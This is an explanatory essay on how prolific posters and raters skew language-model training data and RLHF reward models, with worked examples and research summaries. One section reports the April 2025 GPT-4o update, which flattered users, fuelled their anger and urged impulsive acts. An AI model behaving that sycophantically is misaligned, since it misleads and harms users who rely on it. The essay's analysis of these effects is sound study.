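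DataComp-LM's filter probably has a different bias. Answers on r/ExplainLikeImFive are informal and speak to the reader directly, so there is stronger evidence that GPT-3's filter and the educational ones favor formal prose. In *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), Ma, Huang and colleagues found that DataComp-LM's filter kept too little text related to programming. Models trained on its selection did worse on code than models trained on a selection made for variety. If choosing text that resembles a narrow set of examples can reduce coverage of a subject, it could also reduce coverage of some groups of writers, but Ma and colleagues looked only at the content and variety of the text.

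Together these rules change which vocal users are represented in the training text. Someone who constantly writes short, angry posts accounts for a large share of the posts on a platform but little or none of a corpus like Dolma, while someone who writes long explanations that a community likes is much better represented. Users of the second kind may be less hostile, but nothing in the rules makes their opinions typical of the public, or even of Reddit users.

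### What is known about closed models

Most of this evidence comes from open projects or replicas. Soldaini and colleagues point out that the developers of GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Claude disclosed little or nothing about their pretraining data, not even its size. Li and colleagues make a similar complaint about Llama, Mistral and Gemma, which anyone can download but whose training sets are private. Commercial developers may use rules like Dolma's, stricter ones, or different ones.

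Reddit licenses its posts to Google, and in May 2024 it announced an agreement with OpenAI. Press reports in July 2026 said that Reddit might not renew Google's licence. If the licence lapsed, Google would lose licensed access to new posts, but this would not remove what existing models had learned from older ones.

A licence lets a company use Reddit's posts, but it doesn't show how many of them end up in pretraining, as opposed to appearing live in answers, or how the company selects them. Reddit's developer interface supplies each comment's score along with its text, so a licensee could easily apply a vote threshold or ignore the scores.

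X does not need a licence for its own users' posts. Its terms of service have explicitly allowed it to train AI models on them since November 2024, and it uses posts to train Grok, its built-in chatbot. In 2024 X introduced a setting that lets users keep their posts out of Grok's training.

Opting out protects the person who does it but changes the mix of people whose posts remain. In the example of 100 people, if the three heavy posters at −3 opted out, the average across the remaining posts would rise from 0.96 to 2.21, the same as if readers had voted down all their comments. If people on both sides opted out at the same rate, the average would hardly move. The effect depends on whether those who leave think differently from those who stay, and a developer who sees only the remaining posts can't tell whether they do.

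If a website's owner asks crawlers to stay away and they comply, the crawl leaves out everything written there, including posts by people who didn't want to opt out. Deleting a post can also work as an opt-out, as it did in Dolma, but only if the author deletes it before someone makes a copy.

### Giving each author the same weight

Developers could reduce the influence of prolific authors by giving each post a weight of 1/activity, where activity is the number of posts its author wrote. The 36 posts by a heavy poster would then count as one post in total. A simpler method is to cap the number of posts per author and keep a random sample from anyone who exceeds the cap.

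The table applies both methods to the example of 100 people, where a perfect correction would give 0.12.

| Method | Posts kept | Heavy posters' share of the total weight | Average view |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 450 | 80% | 0.96 |
| At most 10 posts per author | 190 | 53% | 0.63 |
| At most 5 posts per author | 140 | 36% | 0.43 |
| At most 1 post per author | 100 | 10% | 0.12 |
| Every post weighted by 1/activity | 450 | 10% | 0.12 |

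A cap of ten discards more than half of the text but removes only about two-fifths of the distortion. Weighting removes all of the distortion and keeps every post. In pretraining, though, a model would train on a light poster's comment 36 times as often as a heavy poster's with weighting. Repeating text that much works against deduplication, which developers do partly to stop models from memorising passages. Weighting would also reduce the contribution of people who post a lot because they know a subject well.

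Neither method can represent people who never post. Their activity is zero, so 1/activity is undefined, and they have no text to weight more heavily. Suppose another 100 people read the same forum without posting, and their average view is −0.5. The average over all 200 people is −0.19, but the weighted posts still give 0.12. Filters make this problem worse by also removing everyone whose comments are all too short or too unpopular.

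Both methods also require developers to know who wrote what. Reddit comments come with usernames, but one person can have several accounts and several people can share one. Many crawled web pages do not identify an author in a form that software can use. Gururangan and colleagues also warn that tracking authors' characteristics on a large scale would involve a degree of invasive surveillance.

A few researchers have capped the number of posts per author, though not for pretraining a language model. Lee, Kim and colleagues studied Reddit and Debate.org, a debating site where 3,511 users had stated their party. The task was to infer from an argument whether its author was a Republican or a Democrat. Because some users had taken part in a great many debates, the researchers repeated the test with at most ten randomly chosen posts per person.

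The results changed little in absolute terms. One of the best conventional classifiers, which used word frequencies, fell from 0.615 to 0.572 on a measure of accuracy where guessing gives about 0.5. That removed more than a third of its advantage over guessing, though the researchers describe such declines as slight. The classifier may have lost some accuracy because it had less text to learn from. GPT-4o rose from 0.647 to 0.659 and Llama 3.1 from 0.619 to 0.630. The researchers had not trained either of these models on the arguments, so the cap changed only their test questions. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how a cap would affect a model's training.

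*From alternative conceptions of honesty to alternative facts in communications* (2022) is a study of tweets by American politicians. The most prolific account had posted 52,055 tweets, so the researchers repeated their main analysis with a cap of the latest 3,200 tweets per account and got almost the same results. But the cap removed nothing from at least half of the accounts, since the median account had 2,876 tweets.

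## What skewed training text does to a model

To test whether a model picks up a skew in its training text, researchers train copies of the same model on different text and compare the results. Most save money by continuing the training of a pretrained model on a small extra body of text. Their experiments have varied the text's politics, source community and popularity. One team instead trained models from scratch with different amounts of text from a notoriously abusive forum.

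### Partisan text and online communities

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued the pretraining of two early language models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six collections of text of roughly equal size. News sites and Reddit each supplied one left-leaning, one right-leaning and one centrist or non-political collection. Before training, the researchers removed text that a classifier marked as hateful. They then gave the trained models the political compass test, a questionnaire of 62 statements that produces a social score from −10 (liberal) to 10 (conservative) and an economic score from −10 (left) to 10 (right).

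The models generally shifted towards the political leaning of the text they were trained on. Training on left-leaning Reddit communities took RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03, but most of the other shifts were small. Reddit text changed RoBERTa's scores more than news did, by an average of 1.60 points against 0.64 on the social scale and 0.90 against 0.61 on the economic one. Training for longer on more partisan text did not push scores towards the extremes of 10 or −10.

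The questionnaire is a crude measure of a model's views. RoBERTa fills in blanks, so the researchers had it complete the sentence "I ___ with this statement" and converted the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "oppose" into one of four answers. A small change near a cutoff could therefore change an answer. Feng and colleagues also ran a test without the questionnaire, training the different versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech. The version with left-leaning Reddit text did better than the right-leaning one on hate speech against Black people (89.8 to 88.0) but worse on hate speech against white people (85.1 to 86.9). These differences are small, but they fit the idea that a model picks up some of a community's outlook.

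In *Exposing Bias in Online Communities through Large-Scale Language Models*, Wald and Pfahler (2023) trained a separate version of GPT-Neo, a small language model, on conversations from each of six online communities, using 1.5 to 2.8 million post-and-reply pairs per community. They gave every version 266 prompts about social groups, collected 50 replies to each prompt, and scored the replies with a program that rates text from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). The table shows the average scores for prompts that mentioned religious groups. ChristianChat is a Christian forum, Ummah is a Muslim one, and r/NoNewNormal was a Reddit community that opposed COVID-19 restrictions.

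| Further training text | Christians | Jews | Muslims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.300 | 0.236 | 0.170 |
| ChristianChat | 0.316 | 0.225 | 0.080 |
| Ummah | 0.174 | 0.141 | 0.143 |
| r/NoNewNormal | 0.119 | −0.028 | −0.018 |

The gap in scores between replies about Christians and replies about Muslims grew from 0.13 to 0.24 after training on the Christian forum and shrank to 0.03 after training on the Muslim one. Changes like these are more trustworthy than a gap within one model, because the group names themselves affect the scores. For example, the scoring program rates the word "poor" as negative, so replies about poor people score badly if they just repeat the prompt. The original model's largest gap was between rich people (0.427) and poor people (0.007), and some of that gap is probably an artefact.

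Subject matter also affects the scores, since people in a COVID-19 community write about illness and death. Neither experiment can separate a community's opinions from its topics and style, and neither compared a community's frequent posters with its occasional ones.

### Popular posts and ignored posts

Experiments on posts from X address the problem of vocal users more directly because they vary how much attention the posts received. *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (Xing, Hong et al., 2025) started with a million public posts from 2021 to 2023. One training set contained posts of fewer than 30 tokens with more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes in total, and the other contained posts of more than 100 tokens with none.

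Each set had about 1.22 million tokens, and the researchers mixed the two in five proportions. They continued pretraining four models on each mixture, then trained every version on the same 5,000 examples of instructions and answers. These are the results for Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta.

| Share of short, popular posts | Reasoning | Finding common words | Long-context average | Compliance with harmful requests |
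|---|---|---|---|---|
| No posts from X | 77.2 | 91.8 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| 0% | 72.1 | 83.7 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 83.3 | 89.7 | 68.6 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 61.8 | 80.0 | 89.0 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 62.7 | 79.0 | 90.6 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 52.3 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

The reasoning score is the percentage of school science questions that the model answered correctly when told to think step by step. The next column gives the score on one of 13 long-text tests, in which the model has to pick out the most frequent words. The column after that gives the average for all 13. In the last column, higher scores are worse.

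Llama 3 8B was the most sensitive of the four models. It got much worse as the share of short, popular posts in its training text rose from 0% to 100%, although a share of 20% made almost no difference. Reasoning scores fell from 88.0 to 83.5 in Qwen2.5 7B, from 38.1 to 31.4 in Qwen2.5 0.5B and from 90.3 to 86.4 in Qwen3 4B. Qwen3 4B's score for finding common words hardly changed, going from 99.7 to 99.1.

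Xing and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3 8B, selecting posts by either popularity or length alone to separate their effects. The two were only weakly correlated in the posts, which makes the comparison more informative. The table shows how much the scores differed between the two training sets in each case.

| Training sets compared | Reasoning | Long-context average | Compliance with harmful requests |
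|---|---|---|---|
| Short and long posts | −10.0 | −16.9 | +28.6 |
| Popular and ignored posts | −16.6 | −13.7 | +6.4 |
| Short, popular posts and long, ignored posts | −14.9 | −18.7 | +20.8 |

Training on popular posts did more damage to reasoning, while training on short posts did more damage to long-context skills and safety. On the science questions, the model trained on posts that were both short and popular skipped its reasoning altogether in 75% of its wrong answers, compared with 30% after training on posts chosen only for being short.

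It is unclear why popular posts have this effect. The short, popular posts were angrier and more negative than the long, ignored ones, but the experiment didn't vary tone separately.

The contrast between 72.1 and 57.2 exaggerates the effect of simply adding posts from X, because it compares two unusual kinds of post. Xing and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B on the same amount of randomly chosen posts, and on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages.

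| Further training text | Reasoning | Long-context average |
|---|---|---|
| Long, ignored posts | 72.1 | 89.7 |
| C4 web pages | 66.6 | 90.3 |
| Random posts | 66.8 | 76.4 |
| Short, popular posts | 57.2 | 71.0 |

Random posts and ordinary web pages had almost the same effect on reasoning. Short, popular posts lowered reasoning scores 9.6 points more than random posts did. Random posts alone caused most of the drop in long-context scores, presumably because about half of all posts in the collection were no longer than 30 tokens. With training updates a tenth as large, the long-context difference between the two original sets shrank from 18.7 points to 4.3.

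Later training on up to 50,000 examples of instructions and answers, or up to 2.4 million tokens of C4, repaired some of the damage. Training on instructions worked better, but even the best results left Llama 3 8B below the original model. The gap narrowed from 22.9 points to 9 on long-context skills, and from 27.4 to 17.4 on compliance with harmful requests. Reasoning barely recovered, with the gap narrowing from 20.0 to 17.3. Commercial developers use far more post-training, so the damage might be easier to repair in practice.

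Preventing the damage may also be easier than repairing it. *RISE*, a method that estimates which training examples will help a model, picked 5,000 texts from a pool that was modelled on this experiment and was 90% junk. *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (2026) reports that 87.6% of its picks came from the other 10%.

Xing and colleagues also report that training on popular posts increased "dark traits" on a personality test, but the evidence comes mostly from one model. Llama 3 8B scored 39.7 for psychopathy after training on long, ignored posts and 75.7 after training on short, popular ones. Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.3 and 1.1. The original Llama 3 8B scored 2.2, so even the long, ignored posts raised its score a great deal.

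The experiment chose popular and ignored posts by engagement, not by how active the posters were. Someone who posted once and went viral could be in the popular set, while someone who wrote many long posts that nobody liked could supply much of the ignored set. The random sample gave more weight to more active posters, but the study had no matching sample that weighted them equally. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that a badly written post can become popular because its author is influential. They tested abilities, safety and personality, but not opinions about public issues.

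### Left-leaning text and left-leaning models

Researchers can also compare the text that real models learned from with the models' answers, without changing the text. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) did this for three open model families in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*: OLMo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia. They sampled between about 145,000 and 474,000 English documents from each of six training sets, excluding code and mathematics, and used language models to classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

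| Training set | Stage | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (OLMo 3) | Pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 (OLMo 3) | Late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon2) | Pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile (Pythia) | Pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| OLMo 3 example answers | Post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.29 |
| OLMo 3 preference data | Post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.47 |

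Every set had between 1.66 and 6.29 times as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones, although more than nine in ten documents were neutral. The real imbalance may be larger, because when the classifier was tested on news articles labelled by people, it found 75% of the right-leaning ones but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, and often mistook the rest for neutral.

Ceron and colleagues then compared the text with the models on eight policy issues, including migration, social welfare and environmental protection. For each issue they scored the text as:

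(supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting documents + opposing documents)

The score is 1 if every document that takes a side supports the policy and −1 if every one opposes it. The models' scores, on a similar scale, come from their answers to 239 statements from websites that help European voters choose a party. Each model answered each statement 2,160 times, with many different wordings, so that one odd phrasing would not decide the result.

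The scores for text and models were strongly correlated. The average correlation across seven pairings of a model with its training set was 0.88, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. For OLMo 3 and Dolma 3, the correlation was already 0.92 before any post-training.

A correlation over eight issues is imprecise. For OLMo 3 and Dolma 3, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.62 to 0.99. For Pythia, which often gave invalid answers, the correlation was 0.66 and the interval included zero. The issues are also related to each other (people who want more social welfare tend to want more environmental protection), so they provide less information than eight unrelated issues would.

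A high correlation does not mean that models express views as strongly as their training text does. The correlation would be 1 whether a model's score on every issue were half the text's score or double it. We therefore can't determine from the correlation alone whether training preserves, weakens or strengthens the skew.

The correlation can be high even when the text's scores and the model's scores match only in whether they show support or opposition for each policy. Suppose the same four policies average 0.6 in both sets of scores, and the other four average −0.6. Within each group of four, both sets have a standard deviation of 0.2, but the text's variations are uncorrelated with the model's. The overall correlation is still 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.04) = 0.90.

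The biggest obstacle to a causal conclusion is that the training sets are so alike, with stances in the four pretraining sets correlating with each other at 0.96 on average. If a model correlates at 0.92 with its own training set, and that set correlates at 0.96 with another, then the model must correlate with the other set at 0.77 or more, even if it was never trained on it. A set with the opposite stances would be a much better test. Ceron and colleagues accept that their evidence is associative. Feng's experiments are better evidence that text can shift a model's stances, though they used older and smaller models.

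An excess of left-leaning text is also different from an excess of extreme text. In the earlier example of 100 people, the version with five heavy posters at −3 and five at +3 has 225 posts on each side, so the left–right ratio is 1, although 80% of the posts are extreme. If instead 64 people hold −1, 36 hold +1 and everyone posts once, the ratio is 1.78, almost the same as in Dolma 3, but nobody is extreme.

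Ceron and colleagues measured which side documents were on, but not how extreme they were or how much their authors wrote. Newspapers, charities and universities could produce the measured imbalance even without prolific social media users.

### When abusive text makes a model easier to correct

An experiment with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, shows why removing skewed text before training can backfire. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of OLMo 1B from scratch on C4 and added enough 4chan text to make up between 0% and 25% of the total. They kept the amount of C4 the same so that no model would do worse because it had seen less clean text.

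They then tried several ways to make the models less toxic. The table gives toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, for replies to prompts from a standard test.

| Correction after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.12 | 29.07 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 |
| Training on example answers | 39.27 | 37.62 |
| Training on preference data | 38.86 | 27.45 |

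Without any correction, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the model trained without it. After every kind of correction it was less toxic, though by widely varying amounts. Steering worked especially well. This method finds a pattern in the model's internal activity that distinguishes toxic text from harmless text, then shifts the activity away from that pattern while the model generates text.

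Li and colleagues suggest that a model which has rarely seen toxic text mixes its representation of toxicity with those of other concepts, so it is hard to suppress toxicity without disturbing something else. They suggest that more examples make the concept more distinct. In support of this, they found that simple classifiers detected toxicity from a model's internal activity slightly more accurately when its training data included 4chan text.

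*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) had earlier found a similar trade-off. Removing the most toxic 9% of a training set made a model generate about 18% less toxic text by the paper's combined measure, but also made it about 1% worse at recognising toxicity. Because that loss is small, the case for keeping toxic text depends mostly on the newer result.

The newer result comes from OLMo 1B, which is tiny by current standards, and the researchers trained only two copies for each amount of 4chan text. Above 10% 4chan text, toxicity after steering began to rise again. Stronger steering reduced the toxicity score to 2.63 but also made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

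A skew in opinions would also be harder to correct this way. Most developers want as little toxicity as possible, so they know which way to move the model and don't have to worry much about moving it too far. If a model has learned too much from supporters of gun rights, a developer would need a survey or some other standard to decide how far to move it.

### Testing the weight of prolific authors

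None of these experiments varied how much weight each author received. A search found no experiment that changed only the weight of prolific authors while keeping the platform and topic the same, though it may have missed one.

Researchers have already used methods that limit the influence of prolific users, but for other purposes. *Cura* (2023) describes a model that predicts how Reddit users will vote on posts. In training, votes from users who had voted often counted for less, so that the most active voters would not dominate. *Understanding writing style in social media with a supervised contrastively pre-trained transformer* (2023) describes a model trained by sampling authors first and then a few texts from each. But its developers used only authors with more than 16 texts, which excludes the people who post least. The model also learned to recognise writing styles, so it can't show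 how author weights affect opinions.

The closest evidence on how prolific sources influence models comes from state media, where the source is an institution. Waight, Yang and colleagues concluded from six studies in *State media control influences large language models* (2026) that governments' control of the media already affects what models say, through the training data. State media can supply a large share of the text available in some languages; *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) puts it at up to 17.8% of web data for Uyghur. But governments that control the media can also suppress other views, so their influence doesn't come only from publishing a lot.

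A direct test could use the example of 100 people on a larger scale. Imagine a million people who wrote 4.5 million posts about one topic, with the same views and posting habits as in the version where seven of the ten heavy posters hold +3 and three hold −3. Researchers would build two training sets of a million posts each:

- The equal-weight set takes one random post from every person. The average view is 0.12.
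- The activity-weighted set takes a million random posts from the whole collection. The average view is 0.96, and heavy posters write most of the posts.

Both sets would be the same size and contain no repeated text. The researchers would match the posts for length, date and votes, because Xing's results show that length and popularity have their own effects. They would then continue pretraining identical models, one on each set, and ask them survey questions about the topic. If the second model's answers were more positive, activity weighting would be a likely cause.

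Heavy posters might still differ from others in style, and a million posts by fewer people might be more repetitive. Researchers could check for this with a third set that takes most of its posts from equally few authors whose views match those of the whole million. If this set changed the model's answers as much as the activity-weighted one, the heavy posters' opinions could not explain the change.

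The researchers should also repeat the test with equal numbers of heavy posters at −3 and +3. The two sets would differ only in how common extreme views are. This would show whether more extreme text makes a model more extreme, even if the balance between the two sides stays the same. They would need to compare the whole range of answers, since an average would hide the change. Testing the models again after identical post-training would show whether any difference remains in a finished assistant.

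Computing power would not be a serious obstacle. Li and colleagues trained each of their models from scratch in less than 12 hours on 16 chips, and continued pretraining on a million posts would take much less computation. Finding out what the people who wrote the posts think would be harder. Oswald and colleagues surveyed only a few hundred people, so a study of a million posts would probably have to infer most views from the posts themselves.

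## Whose ratings shape the finished model

Far fewer people supply the ratings developers use in post-training than wrote the pretraining text. A few raters can supply most of the ratings, just as a few users write most of the posts. The standard training method gives each rating the same weight regardless of who gave it, so people who rate more have more influence on the model.

### How a rater's judgements add up

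The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers use raters' choices between pairs of answers to train a reward model, a program that gives each answer a score, and then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, set out the usual formula linking scores to choices, known as the Bradley–Terry model:

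P(A preferred to B) = e^s(A) / (e^s(A) + e^s(B))

Here s is an answer's score. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, and an answer that leads by 1.1 wins about 75% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising this loss:

loss = −Σ log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

The sum has one term for each judgement in the data, and no term identifies the rater, so someone who made 1,000 judgements contributes 1,000 terms.

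It is easiest to see the consequence when many people judge the same two answers. Suppose rater i makes nᵢ judgements and chooses A in a share pᵢ of them, and let q be the probability that the reward model gives to A. The loss becomes:

loss = −Σ nᵢ [pᵢ log q + (1 − pᵢ) log(1 − q)]

This is smallest where its derivative with respect to q is zero, which happens at:

q = Σ nᵢpᵢ / Σ nᵢ

The reward model learns an average of the raters' preferences, weighted by how many ratings each person gives, just as an average over posts weights people by how much they write.

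If 100 raters had the same habits as the 100 people in the earlier example, ten of them would make 36 judgements each and prefer A 90% of the time, and the other 90 would make one judgement each and prefer A 30% of the time. The ten would supply 360 of the 450 judgements, or 80%.

- Average over judgements: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78% for A
- Average over people: 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 36% for A

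The reward model scores A about 1.27 points above B, but if each person's ratings had equal total weight, it would score B about 0.58 points above A. Developers then train the chatbot to get higher scores, so it may give answers like A much more than 78% of the time.

In practice, a prolific rater usually judges many different pairs, not the same pair dozens of times. The reward model applies what it learns from those pairs to similar prompts, so the exact average no longer holds, and a rater's influence also depends on which prompts they judged.

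Developers could remove the weighting by dividing each term in the loss by the number of judgements its rater made, which gives 36% in the example. This is easier than weighting authors in pretraining, since a company that pays raters usually knows who made each judgement. The corrected average would be noisier, though, because it would rely heavily on raters who made only one judgement each.

### When raters want different things

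If everyone had the same preferences, it wouldn't matter who supplied the judgements. The usual theory comes close to assuming this, because it treats disagreement between raters as noise around one fixed preference (*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, 2026). But disagreement is common. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined a dataset in which four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. Raters disagreed about which answer was better in about 39% of the pairs, even after the researchers excluded pairs where everyone had only a slight preference or none.

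Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater was. They proved that a reward model trained on pooled judgements ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average win rate against the others. The best-fitting scores have to reproduce each answer's overall win rate as closely as possible, so an answer that wins more often on average gets a higher score. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons between all pairs, and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

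With only two answers, the Borda winner is the one preferred in most judgements. With three or more, a group that supplies most of the judgements can fail to get its favourite. Suppose 60% of judgements come from prolific raters who rank A first, B second and C third, and the other 40% come from people who rank B first, C second and A third. B then wins the Borda count.

| Answer | Average win rate with honest choices | Average win rate if the prolific raters put B last |
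|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% |
| B | 70% | 40% |
| C | 20% | 50% |

When raters choose honestly, A beats each rival in 60% of judgements, but B has the highest average because it beats C every time. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) counts this among the known failures of Borda voting, since A would win a head-to-head vote against either rival. The outcome is not obviously bad here, because B is the only answer that nobody ranks last. But A would have won if developers had not shown raters C, so the result depends on which answers developers choose to compare.

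Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters can gain from misreporting their preferences. In the last column, the prolific raters get A by pretending to like B least. Paid raters have little reason to do this, but an organised group of users might.

Comparisons also don't record how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to each low-income student and wastes time worth 1 point for each of the others. If 20% of students have low incomes, mentioning the grant has an average benefit of 1.2 points, but 80% of judgements go against it. The paper proves that no method can always recover the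 average benefit from comparisons alone.

The researchers propose a reward model that estimates a range of scores for each answer, which can reveal disagreement that a single score hides. They tested it on Anthropic data in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others had judged harmfulness. The answers themselves explained 89% of the variation for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were combined. The method still learns from judgements, so if ten people supply most of them, it will treat those people's views as the most common.

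### Who does the rating

The concentration in the worked example is realistic. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes an early Anthropic project in which roughly 20 crowdworkers supplied about 80% of the data. The researchers reviewed these workers' writing and chose whom to keep working with based on the sophistication and variety of their conversations, on the theory that people who wrote well would also judge answers well. They dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and treated the rest as "of equal weight". Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons, so a different small group could have taught the model something else.

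*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes a related project in which roughly 300 workers tried to provoke harmful answers from models. About 50 of them made about 80% of the attempts. The main results didn't change significantly when the researchers corrected for the most prolific workers. Those results were about how easily different models could be provoked, so they don't rule out that the workers' opinions made a difference.

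Volunteers can contribute as unevenly as paid workers. OpenAssistant, an open project to build a chatbot, collected 461,292 quality ratings with the help of more than 13,500 volunteers. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that a small number of "power users" contributed much of the data and warns that their values are probably over-represented. The project encouraged heavy use by awarding points for completed tasks and publishing daily, weekly and monthly leaderboards. In a survey of contributors, 89.1% identified as male and the median age was 26. Only 270 people answered, and the project had recruited them through its own chat server, so they were probably more active than most contributors.

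Paid raters do not all fit this profile. Google surveyed the American crowdworkers who judged whether answers from LaMDA, one of its early chatbots, were safe. According to *LaMDA* (2022), 46% were women and 27% were Black, higher shares than one might expect from a technology project. But 77% had a college or graduate degree, and only 4% were 65 or over.

These figures are several years old, and companies rarely publish them for current models. The figures also describe who the raters were without showing that other raters would have chosen differently.

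Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) tested this more directly in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, including samples matched to the British and American censuses by age, ethnicity and gender. They asked each person to hold six conversations: two on any subject, two about their values and two about something controversial. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer from 1 to 100. The limit on conversations kept any one person from dominating the data.

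The models' ranking depended on who rated them. Among American participants, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places from its overall position. The small version of Llama fell seven places among participants in Asia, and Mistral's small model rose seven among those in Africa. Some of this variation is probably noise, since rankings from random samples of 100 people also varied a lot. The rankings also depended on the topic. Zephyr did well in conversations about controversial topics but not in unguided ones, and Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern.

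Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting a small group choose one model for everyone. The group picked the model it rated highest, and the researchers measured how well that model suited other participants. Larger groups usually chose better than smaller ones. In the American sample, groups of 100 men chose models that suited the population less well than those chosen by 100 people drawn from the whole sample. Groups of 100 white people seemed to choose slightly better for the population on average but worse for people who weren't white, so the average can hide a loss for a minority.

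No model in the American sample was the favourite more than 45% of the time. That is well above the 25% expected by chance when people choose among four models, but even a perfectly representative group would therefore pick a model that most people didn't rate first.

Public leaderboards and chat logs are less carefully sampled. On Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two models and vote for the better one, and the votes determine a public ranking. Kirk and colleagues describe its users, and those in the chat collections LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, as narrow communities whose conversations lean towards coding and other practical tasks. When the researchers applied the same ranking method to Chatbot Arena's votes and their own PRISM data, OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM and Zephyr did significantly better. Differences between the two groups of raters may explain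 part of this, but PRISM's participants also discussed more controversial subjects, and models scored lower when they refused to answer.

Recruiting a more representative group of raters can correct for who is missing, but not for ratings that don't express a real preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that many ratings are of this kind, because people asked about an unfamiliar question often make up an answer on the spot. Using PRISM and another dataset, they found that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Removing raters at random would also reverse some close verdicts, but they report that the inconsistency leaned in a particular direction.

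### What the GPT-4o episode shows

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a leading model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) said that the update had combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the problem because it can favour agreeable answers. An earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, acknowledged that the company had focused too much on short-term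 feedback.

OpenAI's tests before the release had mostly looked good. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no test specifically for sycophancy and released the model anyway. It later called this the wrong decision.

This is good evidence that people's immediate reactions can be a poor guide to what serves them, but much weaker evidence about the influence of vocal users. OpenAI did not disclose how many people had pressed the buttons, how often the most active users did so, or whether those who pressed them liked agreement more than other users did. If every user had pressed a button once, flattering answers might still have received better ratings. The trial before the release also suggests that vocal users may not explain the result, since OpenAI's measures in such trials include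 how people use a model as well as how they rate it, and usage data cover people who never press a button.

To find out how much vocal users contributed, OpenAI would have to retrain the model, giving each user's ratings the same total weight, and compare the results. It would also need some way to learn the views of users who never rate answers, such as asking a random sample of them.

Vocal users' posts may also help reveal new problems, although they are a bad estimate of how common those problems are. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) examines 137,154 posts from the main Reddit community about ChatGPT. Posts about using it for mental health support or becoming emotionally attached to it began to rise soon after GPT-4o's launch in May 2024, almost a year before the withdrawn update. The researchers show that a monitoring method could have detected the rise by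 October 2024. They also cite an OpenAI study in which only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned companionship or social and emotional issues. People who post on r/ChatGPT are not representative of its users, and they tend to post about what is new or upsetting.

### Asking a panel

A developer can recruit a panel and limit how much each member contributes, instead of relying on whoever volunteers. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, did this by having members of the public help write a constitution, a list of principles for a chatbot. In a method called Constitutional AI, a model uses such principles to judge which of two answers is better, so the principles replace many human ratings.

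For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and geography. They excluded people who had never heard of generative AI, because an earlier trial without this restriction had produced poor data. Participants voted on proposed principles and could add their own after casting at least 30 votes. They cast 38,252 votes, and 275 statements remained after the researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable suggestions.

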